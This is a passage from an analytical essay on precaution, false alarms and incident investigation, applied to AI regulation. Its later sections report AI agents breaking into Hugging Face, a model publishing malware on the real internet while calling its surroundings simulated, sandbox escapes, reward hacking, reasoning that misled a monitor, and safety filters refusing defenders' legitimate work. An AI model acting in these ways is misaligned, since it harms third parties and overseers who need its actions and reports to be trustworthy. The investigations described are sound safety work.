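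The policy also addresses how likely a danger must be before the rules apply. An experiment "has the potential" for a harmful result if relevant experts would expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood". The experts don't need to be highly confident, but a result that is technically possible but very unlikely does not count. This standard is vague, and it concerns future experiments rather than past incidents. But it gives researchers more guidance than the AI Act gives companies deciding whether a causal link is reasonably likely.

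## How often alarms are false and what overreaction costs

A regulator who acts on suspicions will sometimes act on a false alarm, a suspected cause that later proves not to be real. False alarms can be common even if the regulator applies the action threshold correctly. A company that isolated its test computers on many suspicions like the one in the earlier example would be wrong four times out of five and still benefit overall. It would act too readily only if it overestimated the chance of being right or underestimated what its precautions cost. Evidence on both is patchy and comes mostly from public health and energy.

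### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, is the main attempt to count false alarms. The agency's first report on precaution, in 2001, covered only dangers that governments ignored for too long. Its editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

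The chapter draws on an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people at universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles critical of regulation.

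They then counted a case as false only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They looked for this evidence first in reviews by international bodies, then in reviews by national bodies, and then in journal articles. The numbers below come from adding up their list.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
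|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". They examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that four, or less than 5%, were real ones. To measure how often precaution is mistaken, a researcher would instead need to list the precautions that governments took on uncertain evidence and check how many of the suspicions were right. A list of alleged false alarms leaves out precautions that nobody complained about, many of which were probably justified, and mistakes that nobody noticed. If a government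 bans a product and scientists stop studying it, the evidence that would clear it may never appear. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than 5%.

The result also depends on how the researchers define a false alarm. A government may act on a modest suspicion, but the researchers call the suspicion false only once there is strong evidence against it. They therefore don't count undecided cases as false alarms, which makes precaution look better. If all 32 undecided cases proved to be false alarms, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list. That is an upper limit, since governments did not regulate in all 32 cases.

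Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, thinks some of the supposedly real risks are doubtful too. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that Hansen and Tickner treated cautious upper estimates of a danger as its true size, and disputed statistical links as proven causes. He also objects that they called one risk real partly because a company had contaminated its own product, which does not show that the contamination could hurt anyone. Criteria like these could count false alarms as real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

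The sociologist Allan Mazur studied warnings instead of complaints, which is a better way to find an error rate. According to RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, he took health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, including those about thalidomide, asbestos and the food additive MSG, and looked in hindsight for features that distinguished the true warnings from the false ones. His approach still covers only warnings that reached the news.

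### What the four false alarms cost

The most expensive of the four began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and as far as officials knew, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

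About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme that December. Officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The feared epidemic never came. As Hansen and Tickner recount, federal, state and local agencies spent about $124 million on the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed and probably cost the government another $100 million in compensation and legal expenses.

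Even so, the decision may have been reasonable. The 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of a similar loss, a $224 million programme was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 224 / (0.5 × 3,900), or about 11%. Experts in the spring of 1976 had good reason to put the chance higher than that.

A member of the government's vaccine committee also suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the responsible agency thought distribution would then take too long. He had some evidence for this from 1957, when the outbreak came early and only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before infections became widespread. But storing the vaccine would have avoided almost all of the injuries in 1976, and the committee's minutes contain no real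 discussion of that option.

The other three alarms did less visible damage:

- **Saccharin:** The United States required warning labels on this sweetener in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the process responsible does not occur in humans. People could still buy saccharin, and manufacturers developed other sweeteners.
- **Food irradiation:** In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved no further uses until the 1980s. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year.
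- **Southern corn leaf blight:** The same department planned for extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. The disease came back, but did much less damage than in the year before.

Hansen and Tickner point out that all four alarms led to useful research, and that the influenza programme left the country with better disease surveillance. But governments could have paid for the research without the alarms. Hansen and Tickner argue more convincingly that a mistaken restriction on one sweetener or one way of killing bacteria does little harm if people can use another.

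### Two vaccine decisions

Hansen and Tickner list the scare over autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, as an alarm that led to no regulation. They say the suspected cause was thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, but the MMR vaccine never contained it. Some other childhood vaccines did, and American health bodies acted against it in those, but Hansen and Tickner's list of 88 cases omits that decision.

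In July 1999 the US Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal from childhood vaccines. Officials had added up the mercury in the recommended vaccines and found that some babies might receive more than a federal guideline allowed. They used a guideline for a different mercury compound because nobody had set one for the kind in thimerosal. They had no evidence that the doses in vaccines had harmed children, apart from occasional allergic reactions.

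Manufacturers had mostly removed the preservative thimerosal from childhood vaccines by 2001. In 2004 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between thimerosal and autism. Autism diagnoses in California kept rising after the preservative was removed.

Replacing a preservative was a mild measure, but the worst damage came from the advice that accompanied it. The two bodies told doctors to delay the first dose of hepatitis B vaccine, usually given at birth, until new supplies were ready if the baby's mother did not carry the virus. Some hospitals went further and stopped giving it to any newborns. In Michigan, an unvaccinated baby whose mother carried the virus died of hepatitis B at three months.

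In March 2021 European regulators had to respond to a suspicion, later confirmed, that AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine caused rare blood clots. A few recipients had developed unusual clots, often in the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did so on 15 March. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency, having reviewed 25 cases of rare clotting disorders among about 20 million vaccinated people, judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day. On 7 April the agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect.

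The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which uses similar technology, on 13 April. Doctors had reported six cases among about 6.8 million doses. Officials used the pause to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, might make these clots worse. When they lifted the pause ten days later, they knew of 15 cases, three of them fatal.

Neither pause was long, but confidence in AstraZeneca's vaccine fell sharply. In a YouGov poll taken around the time of the suspensions, 55% of Germans and 61% of the French considered it unsafe, and the French figure had risen by 18 points since February. In Italy, the share who thought the vaccine safe fell from 54% to 36%. Some of the drop may have come from reports of the clots, which people would have heard about without a suspension. The effect of the American pause on vaccination is hard to isolate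 because contamination at a Baltimore factory was also restricting the supply of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

European regulators lost trust even though they were right, and the mistake about thimerosal would have done much less harm if hospitals had kept vaccinating newborns. Alternatives mattered in both cases. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses Americans had received, and most people could get another vaccine. European governments that stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine in March had fewer replacements. Likewise, users of a suspended chatbot lose little if they can switch to a similar one, but suspending all chatbots of a certain kind leaves them without any of that kind.

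### The reactors that closed after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and several of them melted down. People argued over who was to blame, but the physical cause was clear within days. The response therefore shows the harm a broad reaction to an accident can do, but we can learn little from it about how to act on an unproven cause.

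Japan first closed reactors in areas with a high risk of earthquakes. Over the following months, as public concern grew, it closed those in safer areas too, and by May 2012 none was running. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity. To avoid blackouts, the government set targets for saving electricity in the summer and urged people to use fans or set their air conditioners no lower than 28°C.

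He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, compared regions with different energy-saving targets. Tokyo's was 15% in 2011, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, never had one. They measured how many more people died in hot or cold weather than in mild weather, and found that extreme temperatures became more dangerous where targets were higher, especially in summer. After allowing for the delay between extreme weather and the deaths it caused, they estimated that the energy-saving campaigns led to nearly 7,710 early deaths a year.

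An earlier study by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi linked the rise in electricity prices after the closures to more deaths in cold weather but not in hot weather. A working version of the study estimated at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country resembled those cities, there would have been roughly 1,100 deaths a year nationwide.

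The two estimates differ greatly, but they measure different things. He and Tanaka found that higher prices explained only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, and that most people were responding to the campaign and to social pressure. Their estimate covers the whole campaign, so it should not be added to the other total. It assumes that nothing else made hot days more dangerous in the regions with high targets. They argue that this is reasonable because the targets largely reflected how much each region had relied on nuclear power. But those regions also went through other changes after the earthquake, and this method cannot rule out all of them.

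The deaths from closing reactors were also avoidable. Japan might have kept reactors in safer areas running, or made sure that elderly people used their air conditioners while offices and factories saved more electricity.

Germany had little risk of a tsunami, but its government also decided in 2011 to close all its reactors by 2022. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha examined the ten that shut between 2011 and 2017. They used hourly data on power plants, demand, prices and weather to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) reports the results of an early version of the study:

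| Effect of the closures | Estimate per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity prices | 4% on the wholesale market | $1.6 billion cost |
| Extra carbon dioxide | 36 million tons | $1.8 billion cost |
| Deaths from air pollution | 1,100 | $8.7 billion cost |
| Less risk from accidents and nuclear waste | About $3 for each megawatt-hour of nuclear power avoided | Less than $0.2 billion benefit |

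Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha first estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. They calculated the number of deaths by combining the extra pollution near each plant with other researchers' estimates of how harmful that pollution is, so nobody can identify the people who died. Their total also depends on valuing each life at $7.9 million. The version they published in 2022 gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

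These doubts do not change the main conclusion. On the early figures, the benefit of avoiding accidents and waste would have to be about 75 times larger to match the costs, and still more than 20 times larger if the closures had caused no deaths from pollution. Someone could still defend the policy by arguing that the usual estimates of nuclear risk leave out most of what people fear, such as the permanent loss of a region. But the German government had not done a cost-benefit assessment.

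The decision was still popular. Toulouse School of Economics suggests this is because people pay less attention to deaths from coal smoke, which are spread across a country and over years, than to an accident that happens in one place, on one day, with cameras present. This is an example of Sunstein's objection that people notice some risks and neglect others. Such uneven attention could affect decisions about AI in either direction. A chatbot's transcript with a teenager who died is concrete evidence of harm, while the teenagers it may have helped remain anonymous. But a restriction also has a visible cost to a few large companies, which can afford to publicise it, whereas nobody in particular complains about a small increase in fraud across millions of people.

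### What overreaction would cost in AI

Researchers have not produced comparable estimates for AI. A precaution against AI incidents might delay useful products, weaken the tools people use for defence, give less careful developers an advantage, or protect large companies from competition. One case of damage to defence is well documented, but the support for the other harms is mostly argument.

Kaivanto (2025) argues that regulators should give the harm of wrongly blocking an innovation as much weight as the harm of wrongly allowing one. He thinks supporters of precaution and innovation can both accept this, provided neither side holds an extreme version of its view. In principle, the action threshold gives both harms full weight, but a regulator who cannot measure a precaution's harm may be tempted to count it as zero.

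#### Weaker defensive tools

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to work out what they had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events. Staff wanted AI models to read the log, reconstruct the timeline, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's staff had to submit large numbers of real attack commands. With the first models they tried, the providers' safety filters blocked the commands because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

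Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost, so the episode shows that this kind of loss happens but not how large it is. The loss may have been small, since the company had the staff and computers to run a large model itself. A hospital or a small business might have had no alternative. The switch also had the advantage of keeping the attack data and the stolen credentials within Hugging Face's systems. The company said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

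These filters existed before the intrusion, as a precaution against people using AI to attack computers. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. (Platformer's editor discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of the companies whose restrictions were in question.) If regulators tighten the filters after the next incident, they might make it harder for victims to investigate later ones.

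A narrower restriction that takes into account who is asking would avoid much of this. Defenders and attackers send the same commands, so a filter that checks only the text of a request will treat them alike. Covino and colleagues recommend a federal strategy that would give government agencies, their contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access to models with strong cyber abilities. On a literal reading, a company like Hugging Face might not qualify, so the list would have to be wider. Providers would also have to approve defenders in advance, because defenders have no time to apply during an attack. Hugging Face similarly advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before they need it.

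#### An advantage for less careful developers

The same episode shows how a restriction can move users to a developer it does not cover. Hugging Face switched for a legitimate purpose, but attackers can switch too, and they have a stronger reason to. If a provider sees someone using its model for an attack, it can close the account and report the person to the police. Platformer points out that nobody can do this once the model is on the attacker's own computer. A restriction on closed models might therefore leave the authorities with less information about attacks, even if it made some attacks harder.

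Openly available models are not necessarily safer. After Hugging Face's experience, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open defensive tools. A coalition it led also argued in a letter that open models help defenders, but acknowledged that developers lose control of a model once they release it. Nvidia has a financial interest in the question, since it sells the chips people use to run these models. Platformer argued that hackers might benefit more than defenders if everyone had a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

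A pause could also increase the overall risk if it helps a less careful rival catch up. When OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, its rivals gained up to two weeks on it. Two weeks matters little to a company with a lead of several months, but several such pauses would matter. The argument is weaker when an incident gives every developer a reason to stop, as it did in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to halt its own security tests. It is strongest when one country imposes a long restriction on work that developers elsewhere can continue.

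#### Delayed benefits

The cost of a delay is easy to exaggerate, because people can usually keep using the previous product. Suppose a new model would be worth €1 billion a year more to its users than their current one. A two-week delay would cost them about €38 million, and a two-year delay €2 billion. A pause that also delayed every later model would cost more.

These figures are invented, and in some areas the old product may be a poor substitute. If a new system could find a treatment for a disease that existing systems cannot, patients would lose a great deal from even a short delay. The loss is hard to see because nobody knows which patients would have lived, a problem regulators already face with new medicines. But the possible benefits of an unreleased model are at least as uncertain as the cause of an incident, so a company that asks a regulator to count them should have to give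 evidence, just as a critic should for a suspected harm.

#### Rules that protect large companies

Many safety measures cost roughly the same whatever the size of the company. If monitoring, audits and reports cost €5 million a year, a developer with €10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, while one with €20 million pays 25% and may decide to leave the market. Users then have fewer products to choose from, so a later suspension does more damage.

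A legislature can exempt small developers if it will accept the risk from their models. That risk is easier to accept for dangers that only the most advanced models pose than for chatbots that talk to teenagers, because a small company's chatbot can harm a user as much as a large company's.

Large companies also help shape the rules. Platformer reports that OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open models after reportedly lobbying in Washington for restrictions on Chinese ones. Anthropic has also lobbied for restrictions, although its chief executive says the company does not want a blanket ban on open models. Both companies sell access to closed models that compete with open ones. They may sincerely believe that open models are dangerous, and they may be right, but a regulator considering a restriction after an incident should ask for evidence from people who would not profit from the restriction.

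## Whether waiting will reveal the cause

A mistaken restriction can do harm, which gives a regulator a reason to wait, but only if waiting is likely to reveal the cause. In the earlier example of the company and its test computers, waiting three months was better than acting at once only if the investigation had more than about a 42% chance of success. Nobody has measured how often investigations of AI incidents succeed. Aircraft and car investigations have a longer record, and two of the hardest show how an investigation can stall even when skilled people have years to work on it.

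### The Boeing 737 rudder

On 3 March 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The NTSB investigated for 21 months and could not explain the crash. Its first report gave two main possibilities, a fault in the flight controls and a violent swirl of air from the nearby mountains. The flight recorder stored only five kinds of data, which did not include the position of the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that turns the nose left or right.

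On 8 September 1994 a USAir 737 rolled and dived in much the same way near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. In June 1996 an Eastwind Airlines 737 rolled against its pilots' commands near Richmond, Virginia, but the pilots regained control and landed. Investigators now had an intact aircraft and a crew who could describe what had happened. Later that year they chilled the rudder valve from the Pittsburgh aircraft and pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it. The valve jammed, and Boeing's engineers found that such a jam could move the rudder opposite to the pilots' commands.

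The NTSB attributed the Pittsburgh crash to the valve in March 1999. Two years later, a decade after the Colorado crash, it revised its report on that crash to give the same cause. Even then it called a valve jam only the most likely explanation, because a jam may leave no marks on the metal. Boeing had argued that a pilot might have pressed the wrong pedal.

More time alone would probably not have explained the Colorado crash. Investigators needed evidence from a second crash and a near miss, and it is dangerous to rely on further accidents to find a cause. Recorders that stored the rudder's position would have helped under either of the original explanations. The FAA ordered airlines to fit a redesigned valve in 1997, before the final report, once engineers had shown how the existing one could fail.

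### Toyota's electronic throttle

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. Many other drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves. Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Critics also suspected the electronic throttle, in which software controls how much air reaches the engine.

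The US government asked NASA to examine the electronics. After ten months, NASA's engineers had found no electronic fault that could explain the reports of sudden, strong acceleration, but they warned that this did not prove there was none. Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, left out this warning when he announced in February 2011 that there was no electronic cause.

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a Toyota Camry that had sped off a highway in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's code for more than a year, testified that a single corrupted piece of memory could shut down the part of the program that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open. He also said NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory was protected against such errors. The jury found Toyota liable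 and awarded $3 million in compensation.

Barr showed that the software could fail in this way, but he could not show that it had done so in Bookout's car, because the failure he described leaves no record after the engine is switched off. Waiting longer would not have recovered that record. NASA had looked for a fault it could demonstrate, while the jury only had to decide what was more likely than not, so both may have judged their evidence correctly.

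Toyota had meanwhile begun fitting its cars with software that cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. This helps if the accelerator sticks or a mat traps it, and it may help with some electronic faults, but it doesn't help a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake.

### How investigators study a model's behaviour

Unlike the people who studied the 737, investigators of AI incidents can put a copy of the model back at almost any moment of the incident, change one piece of evidence, and see what it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, is the fullest public example of this method. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on the real internet during a security test while writing that it was in a simulation.

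Anthropic's staff began with the logs and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes between actions. In 72% of its actions, Mythos 5 described what it saw as part of the simulation. It clearly identified something as real only three times. Taken at face value, these statements suggest that the model made an honest mistake, which is roughly how Anthropic read them in July, when it was hurrying to disclose the incidents.

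To check this, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. So the model could recognise the signs, but something about being in the middle of the task led it to misread them.

Researchers paused the incident at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the software, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when it was promised that nobody operating the test would read the reply, compared with 13% without that promise. Answers like these are weak evidence by themselves because they change with the wording of the question.

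The best reason to abandon the July explanation came from reruns in which investigators added signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to its plan. If Mythos 5 had acted because it believed the internet was simulated, changing that belief should have changed its actions. With the added signs, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, much as before.

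Telling the model bluntly that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. Reminding it which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it was already under way, and found the same pattern in two other incidents.

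Rerunning an incident does not always settle how to interpret it. When investigators replayed the moment at which Anthropic's internal research model had called off its attack, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰). But if a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

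Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which one of Anthropic's tools translates into sentences. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions, but in 44 of these the tool's translation indicated that the environment was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

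Another method is to rebuild the scenario and see how often the behaviour returns. In a simulated version of the security test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an AI system running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The simulation is also flawed for this purpose because a model's claim to be in a simulation is now correct.

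The UK AI Security Institute's tests did not have this flaw, because their internet connection was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. That makes it much harder to dismiss the original incident as a single accident.

### The search through training

None of these methods can explain where the behaviour came from, so Anthropic also searched the model's training records. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0% of its late ones. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated, usually in tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. This also became rarer during training, so training did not obviously reward it.

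Anthropic found a more promising clue in a set of training tasks it had left out of the released version of Mythos 5. The tasks rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. Anthropic had trained one version with these tasks and one without, and it released the one without because employees found it much more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers gave a half-trained copy of the model more of these tasks, and its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1.

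The experiment supports a remedy but doesn't identify the cause. The half-trained copy already reasoned in a biased way, and nobody knows how it learned to. It is also unclear how much of the harmful behavior biased reasoning explains. Several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet took severely harmful actions much less often in the simulated security test. The two tests used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something else made Mythos 5 unusually dangerous. Anthropic suspects reward hacking was the main reason some models tried to escape their sandboxes more than others, but has not confirmed this.

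The company had the model, the logs, the training records and its own staff, but after about seven weeks it still had no definitive root cause. The investigation was still useful for choosing a safeguard, because it established that closing the internet connection would not be enough and that one kind of training helped. Hill would have considered these findings the most important ones for prevention. A company deciding whether to wait should therefore estimate its chance of learning which measure works. That chance may be much higher than the chance of finding a full explanation.

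### What outside investigators could see

Outsiders usually have less evidence to work with. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, once to clarify how it had compiled the data and to run more experiments, and once to supply fuller records after they noted gaps.

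OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), this excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The warnings in May, which matter a great deal to anyone who blames the company's management, therefore fell outside the period. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims.

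Three people had six days to analyze about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Such records could mislead an AI assistant, as Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's monitors. OpenAI did not pay METR, but METR accepted free use of AI models worth about $400,000.

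OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR could say whether a removal was important. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgements during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been different if OpenAI had been legally obliged to let METR in.

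According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators might also retrain a model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner through a narrower first inquiry.

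METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents comes closer to this. Anthropic agreed to provide records from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. The preparations were already useful, because Anthropic's staff came across the fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

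In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement in which METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops and could use internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and said it would require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

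These terms are a clear improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review of its August risk report under the older terms, although it removed nothing. They worked only from the company's internal report.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not the incidents. METR had deep access and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. It said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers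 move faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

Some critics do not think METR is independent enough to deserve that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate incidents. This funding may weaken the objection about staff, but it does not address the one about authority.

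OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. When access is voluntary, the company can decide how much to provide.

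### An investigation board for AI

Federal law lets NTSB investigators enter an accident site, inspect records, test parts, and demand documents and testimony without relying on a company's goodwill. The board can ask a court to enforce those demands. Airlines and manufacturers usually join the investigation and lend their engineers, because they know the aircraft best. But the board decides what to examine, writes the analysis, and can expel a participant. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the inquiry into a fatal crash in California after the company published information about it without the board's approval.

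| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company cooperates | It chose to | It chose to | The law requires it |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI | Agreement between METR and Anthropic | The board |
| Time allowed | Six days on site | Eight weeks for the incidents, extendable by agreement | As long as the board needs |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Narrow categories under the October terms; any non-public information in the November assessment | It cannot edit the report, though the law protects trade secrets |

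The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. The transport secretary must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department. As with NASA's reporting system, the board's separation from the rule-makers makes its powers easier to accept.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency on this model that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. It would receive cases through compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (September 2026) also urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

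An AI board would need powers that the NTSB's founders never had to consider, such as running an unreleased model and searching its training data. It would also need companies to have kept the right records, because even full legal powers would not give it access to logs that no longer existed. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask developers and the firms that run AI agents to keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent used, and to give them to investigators on request.

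Finding experts would be harder, because most people who can interpret a model's internal activity work for the companies the board would investigate. The NTSB deals with a similar shortage by borrowing engineers from manufacturers, and an AI board could do the same if it kept control of the analysis. The board would also have to choose which incidents to investigate. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and a small agency could not spend months on each.

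Legal powers would largely remove the worry Wijk and colleagues describe, because a company could not respond to a critical report by refusing the next investigation. But it might write less down, or avoid internal inquiries that could produce embarrassing documents. The rule that keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits reduces that temptation, and an AI board would probably need a similar one. I think the case for such a board is strong for serious incidents, even though it would sometimes fail to find a cause.

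### Doubts that access can and cannot remove

A company may call a cause unknown when outsiders have not seen the evidence. OpenAI says one model's training "may have contributed" to the Hugging Face intrusion. An outside team with the training records could count how often the training rewarded similar behaviour, and perhaps train a copy without the tasks that rewarded it. The team could also interview the staff who handled the early warnings, which would help settle how far management was to blame. A legislature can make an answer more likely in such cases by giving investigators more access, and a company that refuses access should not benefit from the resulting doubt.

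Other doubts remain even for people with access to all the evidence. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and about how much weight to give its account of its reasoning. METR found that much of the non-public evidence it reviewed had several plausible interpretations. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

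Cotra, one of the researchers who went to OpenAI, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. It argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is still at an early stage. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but a model may have learned to do well on the tests without becoming safer, and an inspector with a legal right to every file would face the same problem.

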